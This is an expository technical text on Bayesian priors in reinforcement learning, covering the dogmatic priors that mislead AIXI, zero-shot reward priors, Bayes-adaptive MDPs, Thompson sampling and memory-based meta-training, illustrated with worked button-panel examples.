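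Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall that an ideal predictor with a simplicity-weighted prior makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence of bits, and that changing the machine used to define simplicity changes this limit only by a constant. But a translator of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of code, can change an environment's weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, or roughly $10^{30}$. A predictor still corrects itself because it sees every outcome, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If the prior discourages the agent from trying something, it may never see evidence that the prior was wrong.

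### How a bad machine misleads AIXI

Leike and Hutter use this gap to construct machines that make AIXI behave very badly. One of these machines makes AIXI indifferent between all actions when only the first $m$ steps count and each step offers two actions. The machine treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask. At each step where the mask has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment. All masks are equally likely, so the environment receives a random action whatever the agent chooses.

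In the two-button tasks, for example, if a fair coin secretly swaps the buttons before each press, all four policies in the table average 1.0, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. Leike and Hutter themselves call this machine unnatural. Its shortest program is longer than $m$ bits, and the argument fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

Their other construction, the dogmatic prior, is more worrying. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, the dogma, and a small number $\varepsilon$. They then build an environment that behaves exactly as the agent would ordinarily expect while the agent follows the dogma. The first time the agent deviates, its reward drops to 0 forever, which they call going to hell. They give this environment a weight of $1/2$ and multiply the ordinary mixture of environments by $\varepsilon/2$.

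An agent that follows the dogma sees the same things whether hell exists or not, so it never collects evidence against hell. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent remains about 99% sure that deviating would send it to hell for good. Deviating is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or just under 0.01, even if it would lead to the maximum reward in the ordinary environments. The agent therefore follows the dogma as long as it expects a return above 0.01 from doing so.

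Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 point for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. AIXI follows a dogma that gets every third bit right, so it averages 1/3 of a point per bit, although random guessing would average 1/2. In a bandit problem, a dogma can likewise keep AIXI on a single slot machine forever, provided that machine pays something. An agent that maximizes only its next reward is unaffected in the prediction task, since later punishment can't influence it.

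The problem affects Bayesian agents in general, not only AIXI, if their prior can be reweighted arbitrarily. Leike and Hutter mention one exception. In ergodic MDPs, where roughly speaking no mistake is permanent, the optimal agent for the prior does approach the best possible return if it looks further and further ahead. This suggests that the problem arises mainly because some mistakes are irreversible, which makes exploration look too dangerous to attempt.

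### Why the score is subjective

The same constructions undermine the Legg-Hutter measure. If AIXI plans with one machine and an examiner scores it with another, AIXI's score can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. The examiner can also keep AIXI fixed and choose a test that gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, while an agent that takes a different first action scores close to 1. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is also a machine under which it scores almost as high as any policy can.

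These are extreme cases of something that already happens with two tasks, where changing $p$ enough can put either specialist first. Requiring the distribution to include every computable environment doesn't prevent this, because each environment only needs some positive weight, however small.

We could try to compare agents without weighting the environments by using Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In a small family of environments, this can rule out some policies. For example, in the T-shaped maze, the memoryless agent isn't Pareto optimal, because it does no better than the agent that turns back if the exit is on the left and far worse if the exit is on the right.

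Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If two policies differ, they must act differently after some sequence of observations. There is a computable environment that reproduces this sequence, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as the first policy would, and 0 forever otherwise. The first policy does better there, so the second doesn't dominate it. For the memoryless agent, such an environment would reward walking back into the dead end. The environment in the proof needs only finitely many states, so excluding very complicated environments doesn't avoid this result.

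*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) proposes comparing agents by an election in which the voters are an infinite list of environments. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so environments with larger rewards don't count for more. A rule called an ultrafilter then determines which sets of environments are large enough to win. But if one agent wins in all the even-numbered environments and the other in all the odd-numbered ones, the rule has to pick one of those sets as the winner, and either choice is mathematically acceptable. The result therefore depends on the choice of list and rule, which Alexander together calls an "electorate".

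### Can we find a natural machine?

The obvious defence of the Legg-Hutter measure is that nobody would use such perverse machines in practice. If there were a natural universal machine, its simplicity-weighted distribution might deserve to be the default. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find one. Müller considered a random process that moves from machine to machine, where a shorter translator makes a move more likely. He looked for a stable long-run distribution, which would have given high probability to machines that are easy to simulate. The attempt failed because the process has no stable distribution.

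A weaker proposal is to pick a reference machine and accept another machine only if each is simple relative to the other. That would rule out machines with very short programs for very strange environments. Leike and Hutter object that the choice of reference machine then raises the same problem.

Their figures for the translators also suggest that requiring mutual simplicity would exclude elaborate dogmas much better than simple ones. Simulating the reference machine on the machine that makes AIXI indifferent takes up to $m$ extra bits, so the test does exclude that machine for an agent with a long life. On the dogmatic machine, it takes only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, or 7 bits when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The translator in the other direction has to contain a description of the dogma, but a dogma such as "do nothing" has a short description.

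One can also require symmetry. Leike and Hutter note that a symmetric prior would give an agent that acts at random a score of exactly 1/2, which seems reasonable. One way to get such a prior is to pair every environment with an equally weighted twin that has the opposite rewards. But this symmetry doesn't determine how agents rank. The two-button tasks already have it, and keeping a winner is the best policy in them. If the tasks are changed so that both payoffs flip after the first press, they remain just as symmetric, but keeping a winner becomes the worst policy.

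Another approach is to leave the prior alone and change the agent. AIXI retains its bias because it explores too little, so Tor Lattimore added deliberate exploration in an agent called BayesExp. On average over time, BayesExp's return approaches the best return still available, whatever machine one uses. But an agent caught in an inescapable trap also meets this standard, because it can no longer do any better. BayesExp must also take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of machine, and ask what a good standard for general agents would be.

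### Priors over reward functions

A neutral distribution may be easier to find for a narrower family of tasks. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent first explores one environment without a goal. A user then specifies a reward function, and the agent has to act on it immediately, without further training. For example, a robot might spend weeks moving around a warehouse and then receive a request to fetch something. The tasks all share the same states and transitions and differ only in their rewards. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes those rewards as drawn from a distribution that is unknown during training.

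The agent knows its reward function before it acts, so with unlimited memory the distribution wouldn't matter, as in the maze with the coloured floor. But as Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, explains, practical methods compress the reward function $r$ into a short list of numbers, $z = \Phi(r)$, and then run a policy $\pi_z$ trained for that list. Many reward functions end up with the same $z$ and so share a policy. If $\beta$ is the prior over reward functions, training should maximise

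$$\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\beta}\left[V_r\left(\pi_{\Phi(r)}\right)\right],$$

where $V_r$ is the expected return under reward function $r$. The prior decides which reward functions it costs least to lump together.

Ollivier proves that once the assignment of reward functions to codes $z$ is fixed, the best policy for each $z$ is the one optimal for the average of the reward functions sharing it. Suppose two equally likely requests share a code. One gives a reward of 10 for reaching the left end of the warehouse, and the other gives 4 for reaching the right end. The average reward is 5 at the left end and 2 at the right, so the robot goes left for both requests and the second user gets nothing.

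Ollivier looks for priors that are as uninformative as possible. The white noise prior gives every state an independent random reward from a bell curve centred on zero. The smooth prior, which Ollivier calls the Dirichlet prior, makes large reward differences between consecutive states unlikely. One prior for sparse rewards makes a single random state the goal and gives every other state zero reward. Another scatters several goals over the environment, each with a random weight that can be negative. As the number of goals grows, this last prior, suitably scaled, approaches the white noise prior.

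Successor features, a common approach to zero-shot learning, describe each state by a list of numbers $\varphi(s)$ called features. Given a reward function, the method finds the weighted sum of features $z^\top\varphi(s)$ that fits it best by least squares, then applies the policy that is optimal for the fitted rewards. Ollivier shows that, for given features, this procedure is the best on average if the rewards are white noise, but in general not under other priors, such as random goals. So researchers who used the method without choosing a prior were in effect relying on a white-noise prior.

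### What each prior teaches

The choice of prior also affects which features the agent learns. Suppose a robot can reach any of 100 cells and stay there, and that the rewards of the cells are independent with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The robot can keep only one number about the reward function. If it keeps the difference between the average rewards of the two halves of the floor and goes to any cell in the better half, it earns about 0.08 per step on average. If it keeps the difference between the rewards of two particular cells and goes to the better one, it earns about 0.56. With the whole reward function it could earn about 2.5. Under this white-noise prior, a cell's reward is unrelated to those of its neighbours, so a broad average is nearly useless.

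Ollivier proves the general form of this result for a single feature. If the agent can reach any state and stay there, and cares enough about the distant future, the best feature is zero everywhere except at two states. A smooth prior also gives a two-state feature, but the two states tend to be farther apart because nearby states have similar rewards. Ollivier sees such narrow skills as a sign that bell-curve priors may not match the rewards people care about.

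Sparse rewards have the opposite effect. If a single reward could be anywhere, a feature that is zero almost everywhere will usually be zero where the reward is. When every task is to reach a random goal, the agent only needs a code that gives each state a different value, and a single number can do that if the states are discrete. This code works very well for finding goals but fails when the tasks also include other kinds of rewards.

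For this reason Ollivier suggests training on a mixture of priors. The score is linear in the prior, so an algorithm can pick one of the priors at random for each training step. A mixture is more likely to cover the rewards that turn up later, but someone still has to choose the proportions. Ollivier also says it is unclear how far mixing would fix the narrowness.

Even the individual priors depend on the data. Ollivier defines them relative to how often each state appears in the recorded experience, so that they still make sense in continuous spaces. Under white noise, the variance of a state's reward is inversely proportional to that frequency. A state that appears a hundredth as often as another therefore typically has rewards ten times as large. Two teams that both use white noise but explore the same warehouse differently will train on different priors.

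The choice of prior matters much less when the agent is strongly penalized for departing from a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data. Ollivier studies this setting in a companion paper, *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025), and finds that, to a good approximation, the best features are the same for random goals, bell-curve rewards and scattered rewards. However, the agent must stay close to the reference policy, and the best features depend on that policy and on the discount factor. Ollivier doesn't know how well the approximation holds in practice and gives no algorithm for learning the features.

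### Using the data to choose the tasks

Both of Ollivier's papers are theoretical, and later experiments count against neutral priors. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) examines the common practice of drawing $z$ uniformly from all directions during training. If $z$ has 100 dimensions but the agent's possible behaviours differ along only 5 of them, most random directions have little to do with anything the agent can change, so all policies earn nearly the same return. If the returns have a variance of 1 along each of those 5 directions, the average variance between policies is only 5/100 for a random $z$, and noise can easily hide a difference that small.

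Bendib and colleagues instead take stretches of recorded behaviour, sum the features along each stretch while discounting later ones, and use the direction of the sum as a training task. This raised zero-shot performance by 20% on average across several environments and methods. Tasks in such benchmarks usually ask for physically plausible behaviour, such as a particular gait or a jump, so it makes sense that training on plausible behaviour helps. The approach probably helps less with tasks that resemble nothing in the data.

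The white noise assumption can also cause problems after training, when the agent translates a reward function into $z$. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) note that least squares fits rewards across all the recorded states, so if only a few states have high rewards, the fit can be good overall and still be wrong about those few. Their method starts from the least-squares answer and adjusts $z$ to separate high-reward states more clearly from low-reward ones, with a penalty that keeps the fitted rewards close to the original fit.

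The adjustment improved performance on 18 of 20 tasks with dense rewards on one benchmark and 42 of 45 on another. For an agent with a widely used type of features, the success rate rose from 77.5% to 88.8% in one maze but fell from 51.5% to 45.7% in another. Tu and colleagues found that staying close to least squares helps more when rewards are dense, and separating high from low rewards helps more when rewards are sparse. This fits Ollivier's analysis, in which least squares is the right procedure for white noise but not for random goals.

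All of these zero-shot methods rely on the user to specify the reward function completely, so the agent receives no further information about its task. Each of Ollivier's optimal policies therefore goes straight to the state with the highest average reward and stays there, rather than hedging. Ollivier suggests that meta-reinforcement learning is probably better when the agent has to discover the reward function while it acts.

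## When the best action differs from one sampled task to the next

An agent that discovers its reward function while it acts can usually do better than always choosing the action with the highest average reward across tasks. How much better depends on the task distribution, how many steps the agent has left, and whether it can remember what happened.

### Four buttons and ten presses

Suppose a panel has four buttons. In each task, one of them gives 1 point every time the agent presses it, and the other three never give any. Each button is equally likely to be the one that gives points, the panel looks the same in all four tasks, and the agent has ten presses.

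An oracle that knows the task would press the rewarded button ten times and earn 10 points. Its first press is different in each of the four tasks. For an agent that doesn't know the task, every first press is equally good, but the later presses matter. An agent that always presses the same button earns 10 points in a quarter of the tasks and nothing in the rest, for an average of 2.5. An agent that tries the buttons in turn and stays with the first one that gives a reward earns 10, 9, 8 or 7 points, depending on when it finds that button, for an average of 8.5.

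Now change only the distribution, so that button 1 pays in 70% of tasks and each of the others in 10%.

| Policy | Equal odds, ten presses | Button 1 likely, ten presses | Button 1 likely, one press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press button 1 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Try each in turn, button 1 first | 8.5 | 9.4 | 0.7 |
| Try each in turn, button 1 last | 8.5 | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| Knows the paying button | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

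The search order made no difference under equal odds, but it can now change the score by up to 1.8 points. If two neighbouring buttons in the order swap places, the agent finds one a press earlier and the other a press later, so the score changes by the difference between their probabilities. The best order therefore runs from the most likely button to the least likely. An agent trained under equal odds had no reason to prefer any order, so it might have settled on one with button 1 at the end, which would not affect its score until the odds changed.

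An agent that gets only one press can't use what it learns from it. The first two policies in the table tie, and which button to press depends only on the prior.

### Belief

An agent can keep track of what it has learned through its belief $b$, the probability of each possible task given its observations. At the start, the belief equals the task distribution (provided the agent knows that distribution). Suppose the agent then takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

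$$b'(M) = \frac{b(M)\,P_M(s',r\mid s,a)}{\sum_{M'} b(M')\,P_{M'}(s',r\mid s,a)}.$$

Each task's probability rises or falls according to how likely the outcome was under that task. If all four buttons start with equal odds and the agent presses button 1 and gets nothing, button 1's probability drops to zero and the other three rise to 1/3 each. If button 1 starts at 0.7 and the agent first presses button 2 and gets nothing, button 1's probability rises to 7/9.

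Noisy rewards make the agent's belief about which button is good change more gradually. Suppose the good button gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad ones 20%. If all four buttons are equally likely to be the good one, a failure on button 1 lowers the probability that it is good from 1/4 to 1/13, while a success raises it to 4/7. The agent may have to return to a button it had nearly ruled out.

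The formula doesn't include the agent's policy. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) show that the policy can be left out because the agent chooses its actions without access to the task, so the choices themselves carry no evidence about it. Two agents with very different policies that see the same sequence of events should therefore hold the same belief about the task.

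Apart from its current state, the belief is also all that the agent needs to remember. An agent that pressed 1 and then 2 without success is in the same position as one that pressed 2 and then 1. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the short general proof. The belief fixes the probabilities of everything that can happen next, so the same continuation is best after any two histories that lead to the same belief.

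### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

Adding the agent's belief about the task to the state turns a hidden task back into an ordinary MDP. The new state is the pair $(s,b)$ of what the agent observes and what it believes, which Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) call a hyper-state in *VariBAD*. The result is a Bayes-adaptive MDP. In partially observable problems generally, the hidden part of the state can change while the agent acts, but here the task stays the same and only the agent's belief about it changes.

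Let $P_b(s',r\mid s,a) = \sum_M b(M)\,P_M(s',r\mid s,a)$ be the agent's forecast of what an action will bring, averaged over the tasks it considers possible. Let $V_n(s,b)$ be the best expected return with $n$ steps left. Then $V_0 = 0$ and

$$V_n(s,b) = \max_a \sum_{s',r} P_b(s',r\mid s,a)\left[\,r + \gamma V_{n-1}(s',b')\,\right],$$

where $b'$ is the belief after Bayes' rule. This is the Bellman equation of the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives in a slightly different form. The Bayes-optimal policy takes a maximising action at every step. It has the highest expected return over the task distribution of all policies that don't know their task in advance.

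One can solve the equation for the buttons by hand, working backward from the last press. There is no discounting, so if only one candidate is left and the agent has $n$ presses remaining, it earns a point on each and the value is $n$. With two equally likely candidates, the agent presses one and earns $n$ half the time and $n-1$ otherwise, so the value is $n - 0.5$. The same step gives $n-1$ for three candidates and $n-1.5$ for four, so the value with four candidates and 10 presses is 8.5. When button 1 is likely, pressing it first has a value of $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 8 = 9.4$, while starting with button 2 and then acting as well as possible has a value of 8.8.

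The same augmented state can be used when the goal isn't a sum of rewards. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses it for an agent that tries to maximise its chance of satisfying a formal specification in an unknown environment.

### What information is worth

In the plain button game, every press that might give the agent information might also earn points. We can separate the two by adding a fifth button that never earns points but lights up the one that does. An oracle already knows which button that is, so pressing the fifth button isn't the best action in any of the four tasks. But if the four tasks are equally likely, pressing it first is Bayes-optimal, because it leads to 9 points, half a point more than trying the other buttons in turn. If button 1 is likely to be the one that earns points, pressing the fifth button first still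 leads to 9 points, but trying button 1 first earns 9.4.

The value of information is how much the best expected return would rise if the agent were simply given the information. It is never negative, since the agent can ignore what it learns. In the game without a lamp, knowing which button gives points would raise the return from 8.5 to 10 under equal odds, so the information is worth 1.5 points. When button 1 is likely, it is worth only 0.6. Using the lamp takes one press, which is worth 1 point to an agent that knows where to press, so the lamp is worth using in the first case but not the second. If button 1 has probability $q$, at least 1/4, and the other three share the rest equally, the information is worth $2(1-q)$ points. The best first action switches at $q = 0.5$, where the information is worth exactly the 1 point given up by using the lamp. *Information-directed sampling for bandits*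 (2025) shows a similar boundary for slot machines, where the optimal policy changes from one machine to another as the belief changes.

The Bellman equation has no separate bonus for exploration, so information adds value only through $b'$, and only where it can change what the agent does later. Zintgraf and colleagues write that the Bayes-optimal policy explores only insofar as doing so raises the expected return within the horizon. The lamp is useless with one press left, but with two presses and equal odds, starting with the lamp earns 1 point and trying buttons earns 0.75. If an agent has several episodes in the same task and they all count, the horizon is their total number of steps, so exploring early may lead to higher returns after a reset.

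A planner can ignore the value of information without anyone noticing at first. *EUBRL* (2025) describes a shortcut called the mean MDP, in which the agent holds its belief fixed while it plans and updates it only after acting. In the four-button game, this agent expects to earn 2.5 because it plans as if it would learn nothing. It actually earns 8.5, because it plans again after each failure and rules out the button that failed. When the lamp is added, the agent earns half a point less than it would without the shortcut. With its belief fixed, it treats the lamp as another button that gives no reward, so it never presses it.

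### A policy that is right in 99% of tasks

An agent can do very badly if it skips this bookkeeping, works out the best policy for each task and follows whichever is right most often. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) give two small constructed examples of this in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They study agents that remain unsure about new tasks after limited training, and they model this situation as a hidden task, calling the model an "epistemic POMDP".

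In the first construction, an agent can "stay", which always pays 0, or "switch". Switching pays 1 in task A and $-c$ in task B, and task B has probability $\varepsilon$. "Always switch" is the best possible policy in task A, so it is optimal with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Its expected reward per step is

$$(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon c = 1 - (c+1)\varepsilon,$$

which is negative once $c$ exceeds $1/\varepsilon - 1$. A policy that tosses a fair coin at each step switches half as often and loses half as much. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the threshold is 99. With a penalty of 150, the policy that is optimal in 99% of tasks loses 0.51 points per step, and the coin loses 0.255.

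| Policy | One step | Two steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always switch (optimal in 99% of tasks) | −0.51 | −1.02 | −5.10 |
| Toss a coin at each step | −0.255 | −0.51 | −2.55 |
| Always stay (optimal in 1% of tasks) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch once, then continue only if it paid | −0.51 | 0.48 | 8.40 |

The penalty gives the rare task far more weight in the average than its 1% probability alone would. Tripling the rewards had a similar effect in the comparison between the two specialists.

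The last row of the table is an addition to the construction, which Ghosh and colleagues use to compare policies without memory. An agent that remembers its first reward can use the first step as a trial. It loses 0.51 points on average on that step, then earns 1 point per step in 99% of tasks and 0 in the remaining 1%. The trial is worthwhile if the horizon is at least two steps, but this threshold depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If the penalty were 10,000, the agent would lose 99.01 points on average on the first step, and the trial would be worthwhile only with a horizon of at least 102 steps.

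The second construction has two equally likely tasks and three actions. Staying pays 0 in both. "Switch 1" pays 1 in task A and −2 in task B, and "switch 2" does the reverse. The best policy in each task is to keep switching in the right way, and staying is never optimal. But without memory, each switch loses half a point on average:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The best memoryless policy is therefore to stay forever, even though staying is optimal in neither task. No method that combines the two task-optimal policies or votes between them could find this policy, because neither of them ever stays.

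Memory changes the best policy here too, because the agent can switch once, see from the reward which task it is in, and take the right action from then on. Over $T$ steps it earns $T - 1.5$ on average, which is 0.5 for two steps and 8.5 for ten. If there is only one step, staying is still best. In both examples, memory helps only if the agent sees its rewards.

An agent without memory sometimes does better by acting at random, and the right amount of randomness depends on its belief about which task it faces. Ghosh and colleagues study a game in which the agent guesses until it is right and loses a point for every wrong guess. The best memoryless policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. If four options have chances of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, this policy makes about 2.2 wrong guesses on average. Choosing each option with a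 probability equal to its chance of being right leads to an average of 3 wrong guesses, the same as guessing uniformly. An agent that always chooses the most likely option never finishes in 30% of tasks. An agent with memory can try the options in order, from most to least likely, and makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average.

Adding the same amount of noise everywhere is a poor substitute. In another of their examples, the goal is at either the far left or the far right of a branching tree. The best memoryless agent picks left or right with equal probability at the top and keeps going that way, so it reaches the goal on half its attempts. If the tree has 20 levels and the agent takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each level below the first, it succeeds on about 7% of attempts.

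### Why exact solutions are out of reach

The four-button game is easy because each failure permanently rules out a candidate. With noisy buttons, each press has 4 × 2 possible combinations of button and outcome, so ten presses have $8^{10}$, or about a billion, possible histories. The belief depends only on how often each button succeeded or failed, not on the order, so there are at most 19,448 possible beliefs after ten presses. In most problems the reduction is much smaller. If there are a thousand possible tasks, a belief is a list of a thousand probabilities, and the Bellman equation needs a value for every pair of a state and a list the agent might reach.

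The difficulty seems to come from the problem itself and not only from the known methods. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) cites a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that finding the best policy under partial observability over a finite horizon is exponentially hard in both the number of states and the number of steps. This result covers hidden states in general, so the special case of a hidden task that never changes could be easier.

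There is some evidence that planning for a finite set of tasks is easier than planning under partial observability in general, though it comes from a different question. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) considers a finite set of MDPs that share states and actions but have different transitions, and looks for one policy that meets a certain kind of goal with probability 1 in all of them. This problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly a very long time. The corresponding problem for partial observability in general is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. However, meeting a goal in every task is different from achieving a high average return, so the result does not directly apply to Bayes-optimal policies.

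Planning is still hard when the agent can't use memory. *Open Problem* (2016) notes that finding the best memoryless policy under partial observability has lower computational complexity than planning over beliefs but is still NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm exists for it.

Zintgraf and colleagues describe two obstacles besides planning. The designer usually doesn't know how to write down the possible reward and transition functions. Even when the designer does, the belief update is often intractable, because the denominator of Bayes' rule is a sum over every possible task.

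Planning by simulation avoids part of this difficulty. The method in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* draws a task from the current belief, simulates an episode in it, and uses the outcome to improve its estimates of the actions taken, then repeats with a new task. It doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule during the simulated episodes, because drawing tasks from the current belief already produces observations with the right probabilities. The method converges to the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations grows without limit. Zintgraf et al. and Humplik et al. instead train a neural network on many sampled tasks so that it learns to behave approximately Bayes-optimally.

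### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 and which reinforcement learning researchers also call posterior sampling, is an alternative that takes less computation than solving the Bayes-adaptive MDP. The agent draws one task from its belief, solves that task as an ordinary MDP, and acts as though it were certain of the task. After a while it updates its belief and draws again.

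For the four buttons, a lot depends on how often the agent draws.

| Policy, ten presses | Equal odds | Button 1 likely |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal, lamp available | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| Bayes-optimal, no lamp | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Thompson sampling, new draw before each press | 8.5 | 9.175 |
| Thompson sampling, one draw for all ten presses | 2.5 | 5.2 |

Thompson sampling with a new draw before each press never returns to a button it has ruled out, and when the odds are equal it matches the best policy without a lamp. When button 1 is likely, the agent starts with it only 70% of the time and so scores about a quarter of a point lower than that policy. If the agent keeps one draw for all ten presses, it can't react to a failure, and in this single run it does worse than always pressing button 1, which earns 7.

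Thompson sampling never uses the lamp, however often the agent resamples, because it takes only actions that are optimal in some possible task, and the lamp is optimal in none. In the second construction of Ghosh and colleagues, when there is only one step, the same restriction makes it pick one of the two switches and lose half a point on average, while it would lose nothing by staying.

Thompson sampling can also search too long for the best action. Suppose one safe button always gives a reward of 0.9, and, of a hundred others, one gives 1 and the rest give nothing. In every possible task the best action is one of the hundred, so Thompson sampling tries them one after another and earns an average of 0.55 in ten presses, while the safe button would have earned 9. Over a thousand presses, the search is worthwhile, earning 950.5 on average against 900 for the safe button. *A Tutorial on Thompson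 Sampling* (2017) warns that the method can do poorly when time is short and a good enough action is available. It points to a variant, satisficing Thompson sampling, that looks only for an action close enough to the best.

When an agent has to move around to learn, repeated guesses waste steps. Zintgraf and colleagues compare Bayes-optimal exploration with Thompson sampling in a small grid with a goal in an unknown cell, where the agent gets several episodes of 15 steps. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells in an efficient order, and from the second episode on it matches an agent that knows where the goal is. Thompson sampling repeatedly picks a possible cell and takes the shortest route there, often crossing cells it has already checked, and needs six episodes to catch up.

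Humplik and colleagues saw the same contrast between two trained agents that searched for a target on a semicircle. Their agent covered as much new ground as it could in each episode, while the other, PEARL, committed to one guess per episode and adapted much more slowly. The agents' paths clearly show this difference in search strategy, but we can't attribute the whole gap in their returns to it because the agents were also trained differently.

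In its favour, Thompson sampling comes with strong guarantees in the long run. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, study the version that keeps one draw for a whole episode. The agent faces the same unknown MDP for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1 per step. They prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, its total expected regret is at most

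$$\sqrt{SAH^3K} + S^2AH^2,$$

whatever the prior. For large $K$ the first term dominates, and the average regret per episode shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. No algorithm can improve on that rate under the least favourable prior, apart from the logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the agent can draw exactly from its belief and solve the drawn MDP exactly.

This guarantee concerns long-run regret rather than a single run at the buttons. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, and with the constants and logarithms set to 1, the bound on total regret stays above the obvious limit of 10 points per episode for roughly the first 5,500 episodes. Ghosh and colleagues similarly point out that when an agent is tested on a single episode of a new task, a policy that exploits what it already knows often does better than one that explores thoroughly for the sake of later episodes.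 So the long-run guarantee doesn't conflict with the poor result in the table. The table is more relevant when an agent is deployed for only a few minutes in each task.

### One unknown shared by every state, or one for each

Getting the odds right in each state separately isn't enough. Suppose four rooms each have a panel of four buttons, and the agent gets one press in each room. In every room, each button has a 1/4 chance of being the one that gives a reward. The same button could give the reward in all four rooms under one distribution, while under another the rewarding button is drawn independently for each room.

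These distributions look identical when rooms are examined one at a time. If each room's paying button is chosen independently, nothing the agent sees in one room helps it in the next, and every policy that presses one of the four buttons in each room earns exactly 1 point on average. If the rooms share a paying button, an agent that rules out buttons that failed and keeps pressing the one that paid averages 2.5 points.

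The best first action can also depend on whether the rooms share a paying button, for example when each room has a lamp that shows which button pays there. If the rooms share one, an agent that spends its first press on the lamp earns a point in each of the other three rooms, for a total of 3. If each room's paying button is drawn separately, the lamp wastes a press and the average total drops to 0.75. The designer of a level generator makes a similar choice when deciding whether to draw a random setting once for a whole level or separately for each object in it. Counts of how often each setting occurs don't show which option the designer chose.

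Goo and Hong compare two such distributions in an example where each episode puts the agent in a random room and allows one choice there. Take 16 rooms and 16 actions. Under their shared prior, a single action is right in every room, and it is equally likely to be any of the 16. Under their separate prior, each room has its own right action, which is always one of the first two. (The odds within a room differ as well, so theirs is not as clean a comparison as the four rooms above.)

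Under the shared prior, the agent has less to learn but learns it more slowly. It lacks 4 bits of information, compared with 16 under the separate prior. Its first choice yields only about a third of a bit on average, because it will most likely fail and rule out just one of 16 actions. Under the separate prior, the first choice in a room always reveals the best action there, so it yields a full bit.

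An agent that uses Thompson sampling makes nearly the same number of mistakes under both priors before it knows the right action, averaging 7.5 under the shared prior and 8 under the separate one. But under the shared prior it has made its last mistake by the 15th episode. Under the separate prior it takes about 54 episodes on average just to visit every room once, and it can still make a mistake the first time it enters the last room.

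## How training on many tasks builds the distribution into an agent

For most problems, nobody can solve the Bellman equation over beliefs, but a neural network with memory can come close to the Bayes-optimal policy by training on many tasks from the distribution. This method, called memory-based meta-training, doesn't require anyone to write down a belief or apply Bayes' rule.

### The training loop

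Take the panel of four buttons again, with ten presses in each task. The agent is a recurrent neural network, which at every step receives new input along with a list of numbers that it produced one step earlier. This list serves as its memory. Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a task from the training distribution, which here means choosing the button that pays.
2. Reset the memory to a fixed starting value.
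3. Let the agent press ten times. Before each press the network receives its last action, the last reward and its memory, and it outputs a probability for each button and a new memory.
4. After a batch of tasks, adjust the network's weights so that actions that led to a high total return become more likely.
5. Return to step 1.

The weights don't change while the agent is working on a panel, so the agent has to store whatever it finds out about that panel in its memory. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts to a new panel through its memory alone. The basic version of this method is called RL², after work by Duan and colleagues in 2016.

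An agent that presses a failed button again collects less reward over the ten presses than one that moves on, so the updates gradually make moving on more likely, even though no step rewards exploration itself.

The designer also decides how long the agent's memory lasts. If the agent gets several episodes in the same task and all of them count, its memory has to carry over between episodes, and training has to maximize the total return across them. If the memory were erased at every reset, the agent couldn't use what it found in the first episode during the second, and training wouldn't reward it for exploring to help later episodes.

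### Why the histories already follow Bayes' rule

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why this loop pushes the agent toward the Bayes-optimal policy. Suppose training draws 1,000 panels from the distribution in which button 1 gives the reward on 70% of panels and each of the others on 10%. If the agent always starts with button 2, it gets nothing on about 900 of them. Button 1 gives the reward on about 700 of those 900, or 7/9, which is the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to button 1 after a failure on button 2. The network encounters this failure many times during training and is rewarded in 7/9 of cases when it presses button 1 next, although it never calculates that probability.

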